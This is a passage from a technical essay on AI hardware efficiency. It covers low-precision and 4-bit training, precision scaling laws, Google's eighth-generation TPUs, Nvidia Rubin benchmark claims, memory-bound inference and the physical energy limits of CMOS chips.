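Sparsity has more room in principle. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to double their peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The first TPU had no such feature because its designers lacked the time. The doubling helps only if developers can remove half the parameters without making the network much worse, so a chip's advertised sparse speed is often a poor guide to the speed it achieves. For example, Meta's utilisation of 38–43% in training Llama 3 is relative to the H100's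 peak without sparsity, and would be about 20% relative to the peak with sparsity.

Keeping only one parameter in four would allow another doubling. Dally suggests this, along with skipping zeros among the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Those zeros are harder to exploit because their positions change with every input.

A larger die raises the speed of each unit sold, but it doesn't make an operation cheaper. Each half of the B200 is already as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, so Nvidia had to join two dies. Adding a third or fourth would increase the cost and power use roughly in proportion. The manufacturing process can still improve, although shrinking transistors is getting harder.

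The remaining factor, number formats, is also the largest. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, which would leave a single bit. Whether 4 bits are enough depends on the use. Training is harder to do with so few bits because it relies on many small corrections that rounding can erase.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

A 4-bit floating-point number, or FP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. A model's parameters and activations span a much wider range, so chips store them in small blocks, each with a shared scale factor. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number.

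Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.30. The scale is then about 0.05, which maps 0.30 to 6, the top of the range. A value of 0.11 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and is read back as 0.10. A value of 0.01 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero and is lost.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes three main ways to limit the damage:

- **Random rounding.** When rounding the numbers that tell the network how to change, the chip turns 2.2 into 2 with a probability of 80% and into 3 with a probability of 20%. The average is still 2.2, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps.
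- **Mixing.** One very large number in a block forces the others towards zero. Adding and subtracting the numbers in a fixed pattern spreads it out, turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), for example. Doing the same to both matrices leaves their product unchanged.
- **Exceptions.** The most sensitive layers stay at 16 bits. These were 16% of the linear layers, which do the multiplication by parameters. Attention and the master copy of the parameters also kept higher precision.

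With these methods, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about as much compute as training Llama 3 8B, and compared it with an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse at programming (56.7% against 59.5%). Its loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the training and a little over 1.5% higher at the end.

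Closing a loss gap of even 1.5% takes a lot of extra training, because most of a large model's loss is unavoidable. Nvidia's comparison of NVFP4 with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, can be used to estimate how much. When training an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 ended up about one percentage point further behind the 16-bit baseline than NVFP4, and it needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5% would take roughly 55% more training.

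Keeping some layers at 16 bits also reduces the speed gain from 4-bit training. On Nvidia's GB200, 4-bit matrix multiplication is twice as fast as 8-bit and four times as fast as 16-bit. If 16% of the linear layers stay at 16 bits and the rest use 4 bits, the linear layers take 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the time they would take entirely at 16 bits. Entirely at 8 bits, they would take 0.5 of that time, so the 4-bit run is only about 1.35 times as fast as the 8-bit one. On the newer GB300, where 4-bit multiplication is three times as fast as 8-bit, the 4-bit run is about 1.65 times as fast.

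By this rough estimate, a developer who wanted the same loss gained little or nothing by moving from 8 to 4 bits in 2025. The test scores suggest the practical penalty was smaller than the loss implies. Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits for the last part of training reduced the gap.

Methods have improved since then. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. Compared with 16-bit training, loss was just under 1.2% higher for a model with 8 billion parameters and just under 0.81% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. At the rate estimated above, closing the smaller gap would take less than 30% more training, so 4-bit training on a GB300 should now bring a modest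 saving.

In the same experiments, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model was in 4 bits, although a similar recipe had worked on small models and short runs. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first. These results are a reason for caution about going below 4 bits, because most evidence for doing so comes from runs too short to reveal such problems.

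### Is there a best number of bits?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models with 3 to 16 bits to find out how precision affects loss. They found that using fewer bits has about the same effect as having fewer parameters. If every number in the calculation has P bits, a model with N parameters performs like a full-precision model with

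N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. The cube is there because the parameters, the activations and the numbers stored for attention each lose precision separately.

Operations with fewer bits take less compute, but the model then needs more parameters to reach the same loss. If the compute per operation is proportional to the number of bits, P, the training compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to P / (1 − e^(−P/γ))³, where γ measures the model's sensitivity to low precision. Kumar and colleagues found that this is lowest at 7 to 8 bits. A γ of about 3.9 reproduces that result and gives the following values.

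| Bits | Parameters that still count | Training cost for the same loss (8 bits = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 95% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.6 |

At 4 bits, a model has to be almost four times as large to compensate for the lost precision, and below that the extra size needed grows quickly. Kumar and colleagues concluded that efforts to lower precision might have to stop before going below 4 bits.

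However, the optimum depends on the chip, and Nvidia has partly shifted it by building more 4-bit units into the GB300. That chip performs 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones, rather than twice as fast. With that ratio, the same formula gives a cost about 16% lower for 4-bit training than for 8-bit.

The best number of bits also depends on the training method. *QuEST* (2025) uses the same kind of formula but fits a separate multiplier for each number of bits. With its improved training method, 4 bits was slightly better than 3 and clearly better than anything higher. Training stayed stable even with 1-bit parameters and activations, but 1 bit was not the best choice. Better methods therefore moved the optimum from about 8 bits to about 4 within a few months, and might move it again.

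Larger training runs may need higher precision. Kumar and colleagues predict that the best precision stays the same at any scale if developers can choose the model's size. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that it rises with compute, and that beyond a certain amount of data, further training makes a low-precision model worse. The disagreement matters for frontier models because they use far more compute than the largest model Kumar's team tested, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 26 billion tokens. The 4-bit runs with trillions of tokens show that low precision can work at much larger scales, but not which precision is best.

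Inference can use fewer bits than training because the parameters no longer have to change. The easiest method is to train a model at 16 bits and round its parameters afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more damage the longer the model has trained, probably because the parameters then hold more information. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text, and extra training can then make the rounded version worse.

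Developers can avoid much of the damage by rounding the parameters during training, so that the network adapts. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies this approach at very low precision and also finds diminishing returns from each added bit. Rounding only the parameters reduces the amount of data a chip has to fetch, which is the bottleneck when generating text for a single user. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since GPUs need both inputs of a multiplication in the same format.

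A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 GB at 16 bits. The B200 can read 8,000 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens per second for one user. At 4 bits the limit rises to about 230, and at 1 bit to about 900. A 1-bit model would probably need more parameters to be as good, which would offset part of this gain.

Perhaps 1.2× remains from instructions, 2× to 4× from number formats and 2× from sparsity, which multiply to about 5× to 10×. Dally forecast about 10× from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He may be optimistic about his company's products, but even his figure is 500 times smaller than the past gain.

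An experimental Nvidia chip suggests that a tenfold gain in energy efficiency is technically possible. It reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about 17 times the H100's peak of 5.7 trillion (4,000 trillion at 700 watts). Some of that gain comes from using 4-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. Much of the rest probably comes from running at a very low voltage, with the clock at about a twelfth of the chip's maximum speed. A product designed that way would need far more silicon for the same speed, so it would save electricity but cost more to build.

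### Separate chips for training and inference

Even if arithmetic units have little waste left, designers can still specialise everything around them. In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, though each can do both jobs. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had expected demand for inference to grow and decided that AI agents justified a separate chip. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give the specifications in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, and Tom's Hardware gives those of the previous generation in *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*.

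| | Ironwood (7th generation) | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 4,614 (8-bit) | 12,600 (4-bit) | 10,100 (4-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 7,370 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| Memory (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory on the chip itself (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |

The 8t has 2.7 times Ironwood's peak speed. Gupta and Mugazambi report that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the matrix units, so all other changes contribute a factor of only about 1.4. As with Nvidia's B200, much of the latest gain comes from switching to a lower-precision number format, and Google can make that particular switch only once. The 8t's memory bandwidth is lower than Ironwood's.

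The 8i has less arithmetic capacity and more memory bandwidth than the 8t, because inference reuses each parameter less often than training does. With 4-bit parameters, the 8t would have to serve about 480 users at once before its arithmetic units, rather than its memory bandwidth, became the bottleneck. The 8i would reach that point at about 290. These figures ignore the record of earlier text that a model keeps for each user, which also uses memory bandwidth. Google tripled the 8i's on-chip memory partly to hold more of that record close to the arithmetic units.

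The two chips also use different networks. In a group of 1,024 chips, the 8t links each chip to its neighbours in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid that wraps around at the edges, so the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. This works well for training, where chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may have to send a token to any other, so the 8i uses more long-distance links and needs at most seven steps. Google says the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, especially where users need fast answers from large mixture-of-experts models.

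In November 2026 Google added two more versions without designing a new chip for either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx is for customers who need to keep their data confidential, and combines the 8t's silicon with different host processors and the 8i's type of network. The 8i Max is for long texts and puts two 8i chips in one package. That should give it about 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

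According to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), Google explained that designing a new chip takes years, while building a new system around an existing chip lets it respond quickly to customers' needs. This kind of specialisation can reduce the time that arithmetic units spend waiting for data, but it cannot make the arithmetic more efficient, because the 8i Max uses the same chip as the 8i.

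## How fast are AI chips improving in price, energy and useful work?

Since 2023, the peak performance of AI chips per dollar has grown about 49% a year. For AI agents, which work with long texts, useful capacity has recently grown faster than peak speed, because memory and the links between chips limit this work more than arithmetic does. Nvidia's newest system is 1.4 to 67 times better than its predecessor, depending mainly on how fast each user needs an answer.

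### Peak performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimated how many units of 24 chips their makers sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and at what price. It then divided the total performance by the total spending:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

Chips that buyers spend more on count for more in the quarterly values. A fit to the 12 values shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. The interval comes from resampling the data, so it probably leaves out errors in the estimated prices.

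Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending still went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. It then grew roughly 2× a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 made up 79% of spending.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. Over about nine years, that is also an improvement of 49% a year, which suggests that this rate is not unusual.

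Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 10,000 trillion 4-bit ones gets the same score for both. This removes much, but not all, of the apparent progress from switching to shorter numbers. The GB300 does 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones, so its 4-bit score is 50% higher than its 8-bit score, and Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit score.

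The trend fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly table falls from 49% to about 40% a year if the GB300 is counted at its 16-bit speed to keep the number format fixed. This assumes that the other chips double in speed each time the number of bits halves, as the H100 and GB200 do. At 16 bits, the GB300 is about 12% worse value than the GB200, so its advantage depends on developers using 4-bit numbers.

The speed of individual chips has followed a similar trend. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that 16-bit performance has grown 43% a year. If prices per chip rose over the same period, 16-bit performance per dollar would have grown more slowly.

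In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's sixth-generation TPU offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI uses the price that each chip's main owner pays. Google pays roughly the cost of production plus a manufacturing partner's margin, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's much higher margin. An outside buyer would probably have paid more than Google did for the TPU. Because the prices include these margins, a cut in Nvidia's margin would raise measured performance per dollar even if its chips stayed the same.

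### Operations per joule

Dally's comparison of Nvidia chips from 2012 and 2024 shows a 1,250-fold gain in peak operations per joule, an average of 81% a year. Shorter numbers and sparsity account for a factor of 64. Without them, the gain is about 20-fold, or 28% a year. Much of this smaller gain came from matrix instructions, which have little room for further improvement.

These figures are for arithmetic at peak speed. The energy used per token also depends on how much of the time the arithmetic units are in use.

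### When memory sets the pace

A simple model called the roofline gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular task:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

*AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, lists the B200 chip as performing up to 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and reading 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. To reach that peak speed, the chip has to perform 1,125 operations for each byte it reads from memory.

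Suppose a B200 runs Llama 3 70B with 4-bit parameters for a single user. For each token, the chip reads all 70 billion parameters, or 35 GB, from memory and performs two operations with each. That is 4 operations per byte, which limits the chip to 32 trillion operations per second, or 0.4% of its peak. Reading the parameters takes 4.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic alone would take 0.016 milliseconds.

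A chip that serves several users at once can use each fetch of the parameters for all of them. If parameters were the only data to fetch, the B200 could serve about 280 users at full speed before arithmetic became the limit. But the chip must also fetch the KV cache, a record of each user's text that the model uses for attention, and users with different texts cannot share it. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 2.7 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens.

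The estimates below assume that every user's text is that long and that the chip can fetch data while calculating.

| Users | Data fetched per step | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second in total | Arithmetic units busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 GB | 212 | 212 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 56 GB | 142 | 1,130 | 3% |
| 50 | 169 GB | 47 | 2,360 | 6% |

Serving 50 users at once instead of 1 raises a B200's total output 11-fold but makes each user's answer 4.5 times slower. The chip's 180 GB of memory can't fit many more users, and its arithmetic units are still idle 94% of the time. Doubling its peak speed would therefore make almost no difference in this case.

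Batching is harder with mixture-of-experts models. Different tokens need different sub-networks, so a batch has to fetch all of the model's parameters, not just the active ones, as the chip designer Reiner Pope explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). A large batch therefore has to fetch about 33 times as many parameters as a single user does, and it needs about 33 times as many users as a dense model would to reuse each parameter equally often.

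Such a model has to be spread over many chips, so the links between them matter too. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared B200s, linked in groups of 8, with GB200s, which are the same generation but linked in racks of 72. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as each B200. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly vanished because the batches were small enough for 8 GPUs to handle well. Peak speed per GPU can't explain either result.

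A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck at this stage. Many operators now use separate groups of GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers, which lets them tune each group for its own bottleneck.

### The memory wall

Arithmetic has improved faster than memory bandwidth for decades, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and Rubin (2026) chips, while memory bandwidth grew 11-fold. To use all of Rubin's arithmetic capacity, a program therefore has to do about five times as much arithmetic per byte read from or written to memory as it did on the A100.

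Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Rubin has 2.8 times the GB300's memory bandwidth, or about 22 trillion bytes per second. To reach its advertised peak of 50,000 trillion operations per second, Rubin must do over 2,200 operations for each byte it reads from memory, about twice as many as the B200. Ibarra and colleagues doubt that Rubin shortens the delay before data starts to arrive, which matters most when batches are small.

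Fetching fewer bytes also eases the problem. Rubin can store each parameter as a 3-bit code that points to one of eight values in a table. Each block of 512 parameters has its own 64-bit table, so the average is 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits per parameter. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this reduces storage from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,090 GB. The multiplication still uses 8-bit numbers, so the method reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. The loss in model quality will depend on how well developers choose the eight values.

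### What software can recover

Training makes better use of a chip because it uses each fetched parameter for a very large number of tokens. Even so, Meta used only about 40% of its chips' peak computing capacity when training its largest Llama 3 model. Chips lose time when they exchange data, wait for each other, or run steps that involve little arithmetic per byte. Perfect software could have made that run at most about 2.5 times faster.

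Attention used to be one of the wasteful steps. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each layer of Llama 3 70B produces 64 tables of 67 million comparison scores each. A straightforward program writes each table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads them again to compute a weighted average. At 16 bits per value, that moves 537 MB per table, which takes an H100 about 0.16 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take 0.034 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle about four fifths of the time.

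FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this by never writing the full table to main memory. It works through the text in blocks small enough for the chip's own fast memory. It can compute a weighted average without holding all the weights at once by keeping two running totals, the sum of the weights and the weighted sum of the values. Suppose the first block has the values 10 and 20 with weights 1 and 3. The totals are then 4 and 70. If the next block has the value 30 with a weight of 4, the totals become 8 and 190, and the average is 190/8 = 23.75. The result is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding.

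Software can also put idle arithmetic units to use. In speculative decoding, a small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If three guesses are right, the chip produces at least three tokens while fetching the main model's parameters only once.

Software gains are largest soon after a chip's release. Patel and colleagues found that the B200's throughput with one popular program doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. The older H200 did not improve over four months in one of their tests, because it was already close to its theoretical limit.

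### An index of useful capacity

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes its method. In the standard task, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate accounts for memory size, memory bandwidth, links between chips and low-precision arithmetic.

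Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for AI inference grew 4.6× in a year (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×), while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. It compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, so both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rise of about 1.8× in inference capacity per unit of peak compute.

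Blackwell accounts for most of the difference. It provided about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak compute. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 does as much inference as eight H200s. Memory bandwidth can explain only a small part of that gain, since it rose from 4.8 trillion bytes per second on the H200 to 8 trillion on the B200. The rest comes from faster arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, linking 72 GPUs together, and larger memory.

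Adding memory to a server increases its cache space by a larger percentage than its total memory, because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount and the caches get the rest. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but in tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that a server with B300s had room to cache about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million for one with B200s.

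Epoch AI's index estimates chips' potential. In a check against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the modelled figure. The growth rate would still be right if all chips fell short by the same factor, but newer chips may fall further short because their software is less mature.

Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. It estimates that inference capacity per GPU will rise about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin, compared with 8-fold from the H200 to the GB300.

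### Is Rubin 2 times better or 30?

Nvidia advertises a much larger gain than 2.2-fold. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as a GB300 rack, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia measured this itself, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and the AgentX benchmark, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

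AgentX is part of InferenceX, a set of open tests that SemiAnalysis runs on chips from several makers. It imitates coding agents by replaying the pattern of recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the test uses artificial text but keeps the original lengths, pauses and sub-agents. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

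Ibarra and colleagues, at SemiAnalysis, had found much smaller gains a month earlier with an older model, DeepSeek R1, and short texts. They tested the GB300 themselves, but their Rubin figures came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which had tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. The ratio was 5.4 at 300, where the GB300 was at the very end of its range. Only Rubin could run the model at 350.

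CoreWeave got its headline figure of 10 times by comparing Rubin with the GB200 running 2025 software, at about 150 tokens per second per user, the speed where the gap was widest.

Such different ratios can all be correct, as a simplified example shows. Each inference step produces one token per user. Suppose a step on an old system takes 5 milliseconds for fixed work, such as fetching parameters, plus 0.1 milliseconds per user. A new system is twice as fast at both, so its step takes 2.5 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds per user. If every user must get 100 tokens per second, a step can take at most 10 milliseconds. The old system can then serve (10 − 5)/0.1 = 50 users, and the new one can serve (10 − 2.5)/0.05 = 150, three times as many.

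| Required tokens per second per user | Users on old system | Users on new system | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 150 | 350 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| 125 | 30 | 110 | 3.7 |
| 192 | 2 | 54 | 27 |
| 250 | 0 | 30 | no limit |

The new system is only twice as fast, but it can serve 27 times as many users when the required speed is just below the old system's maximum of 200 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's claim of an up to 30-fold improvement seems to depend on this effect, because SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the GB300 as unable to reach 200 tokens per second per user with the same model on AgentX.

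SemiAnalysis's later AgentX results for Rubin vary even more widely. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that Rubin delivers up to 67 times the GB300's throughput per dollar at 170 tokens per second per user. But in SemiAnalysis's model, Rubin would earn only 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup. The revenue advantage is probably so much smaller because an operator who can choose the speed would avoid running the GB300 near its limit.

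The same thing happened with the previous generation. Patel and colleagues found that the GB300 had up to 100 times the H100's performance, or up to 65 times when both chips used 8-bit numbers. But Epoch AI used a model to estimate that the GB300 has only 8 times the H200's performance.

Results from other uses of Rubin mostly fall between these extremes. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 and did over 10 times as much agent work per watt. The agent result was for Kimi K3 at equal response speed and was still awaiting confirmation, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. The coding company Cognition, the first to run production work on CoreWeave's Rubin racks, got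 up to 4.8 times the GB200's throughput in inference and 3.8 times per GPU in reinforcement learning (*Покупать физический сервер необязательно*, 2026).

A factor of about 2 better describes general progress, because it applies to training and to inference at ordinary speeds. The larger ratios matter to users who need very fast answers, which older chips could provide only at great expense or not at all.

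Rubin's advantage per dollar is smaller than its advantage per megawatt. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running Rubin costs $3.57 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as many tokens on Rubin as on the GB200, and at 200 it bought 3 times as many. These gaps will probably widen, because Rubin's software was new, while the GB200's had been improving for well over a year.

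Google's chips now also compete on cost when outside customers pay for them, so their advantage doesn't come only from Google's low purchase price. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested the seventh-generation TPU on AgentX. Running the model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, the TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper when they used 4-bit numbers, with some loss of quality. With Qwen3.5, the 8-bit TPU at least matched the GB300 even when the GB300 used 4 bits. The TPU's cost advantage depends on the model and on how much precision the customer will give up.

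## How far are today's chips from the limits of physics?

Chips made in the conventional way could probably become 150 to 300 times more energy-efficient, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of five. The Landauer limit seems to allow an improvement of several million times, but most of that gap disappears after accounting for how real circuits multiply numbers and how much energy they need to resist noise. The human brain might be hundreds of times more efficient than a current chip or 15 times less efficient, depending on how much compute it takes to match the brain.

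### When transistors stop shrinking

Smaller transistors use less energy and leave room for more arithmetic units. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when the shrinking will end in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explained 95% of the variation in speed: the number of cores and the process size, the figure in nanometres that names each manufacturing generation. Their forecast works in three steps:

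1. Extend the past trends in both features.
2. Stop the shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.5 nanometres, so little can be smaller.
3. Keep adding cores by giving each one fewer transistors, until the number per core nears the lowest that past GPUs have used.

In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. A GPU would then perform 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision.

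Rubin is already in that range. Nvidia lists its 32-bit speed as 1.3×10^14 FLOP/s, although it needs two dies to reach that speed, each only about as fast as an H100. But the forecast leaves out tensor cores, which in Rubin perform 3.5×10^16 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, about 270 times its 32-bit speed. We would therefore learn little about AI from even a correct forecast for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

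Process names such as "3-nanometre" are also a poor measure of transistor size. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* calls these names marketing and recommends real dimensions such as the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. A "3-nanometre" process has a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian chip research institute, keeps the gate pitch at 42 nanometres from the "1-nanometre" generation to the "0.5-nanometre" one. According to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), the names continue down to "0.3 nanometres", less than the repeat distance of a silicon crystal.

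In this sense, shrinking has nearly ended. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an older industry white paper that predicted traditional scaling would stop by about 2024. That prediction now looks roughly right. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

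Designers can still fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them, and imec expects much of the future gain in density to come from stacking. Epoch AI cites an estimate that density can still grow 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. However, a stacked chip has to get rid of more heat from the same area unless each operation uses less energy, so energy per operation is a better measure of the room for improvement than transistor size.

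### The energy limit of conventional silicon

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of silicon transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient such chips could become at 4-bit arithmetic. They considered the energy needed to switch transistors and to send signals along the wires between them. They found that the current leaking through idle transistors was negligible in most cases.

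The switching energy is the number of transistors that switch per operation times the energy per switch. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. Real chips also need control logic, so Ho and colleagues used a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. For the energy per switch, they used 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, 300 switches and 1.7×10^-19 joules, gives 5×10^-17 joules per operation.

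A wire loses energy each time the chip charges and discharges it:

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is how much charge the wire holds per volt. Comparing Ho and colleagues' figures for current chips with the midpoints of their ranges for an ideal chip shows where the savings would come from.

| | Current chips | Ideal chip | Saving |
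| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance per metre | 2×10^-10 F | 6×10^-11 F | 3× |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 49 nm | 5× |
| Voltage | 0.7 V | 0.24 V | 8× |

Together these would make each wire about 130 times more efficient. With 300 wires per operation, the ideal chip would lose about 5.5×10^-17 joules in its wires, almost the same as in its transistors.

Adding the two midpoints gives a limit of about 9×10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from their ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7×10^15. Their estimate is lower because a high value for either energy cost raises the total more than a low one reduces it. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between 9×10^14 and 2.4×10^16.

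The largest saving is also one of the most doubtful. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years, but voltage matters more because energy scales with its square. Some engineers think a practical chip needs at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 to keep leakage low and another 0.3 to deliver enough current. At 0.5 volts, the midpoint estimate falls by a factor of 2.6.

Low voltage also makes a chip slower. Nvidia's experimental low-voltage chip ran far below its maximum speed, and its energy efficiency was still only about a fiftieth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit.

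### How much of the gap newer chips have closed

Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100, which performs about 1.4×10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Their limit was for 4-bit operations, and the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided it by 16. This gave a 16-bit limit of 2.9×10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

Rubin's best advertised figure is 5×10^16 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Tom's Hardware reports, from an unofficial source, that Nvidia raised the chip's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin would perform 2.2×10^13 operations per joule, about 15 times the H100's figure. The factor of 13 between this and the limit understates the remaining room, because it compares 4-bit operations with a limit for 16-bit ones. The table below compares figures at the same precision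 and leaves out sparsity.

| Operations per joule | Limit | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Gap left for Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2.9×10^14 | 1.4×10^12 | 2.3×10^12 | 1.7×10^12 | 170× |
| 8-bit | 1.2×10^15 | 2.9×10^12 | 4.5×10^12 | 7.6×10^12 | 150× |
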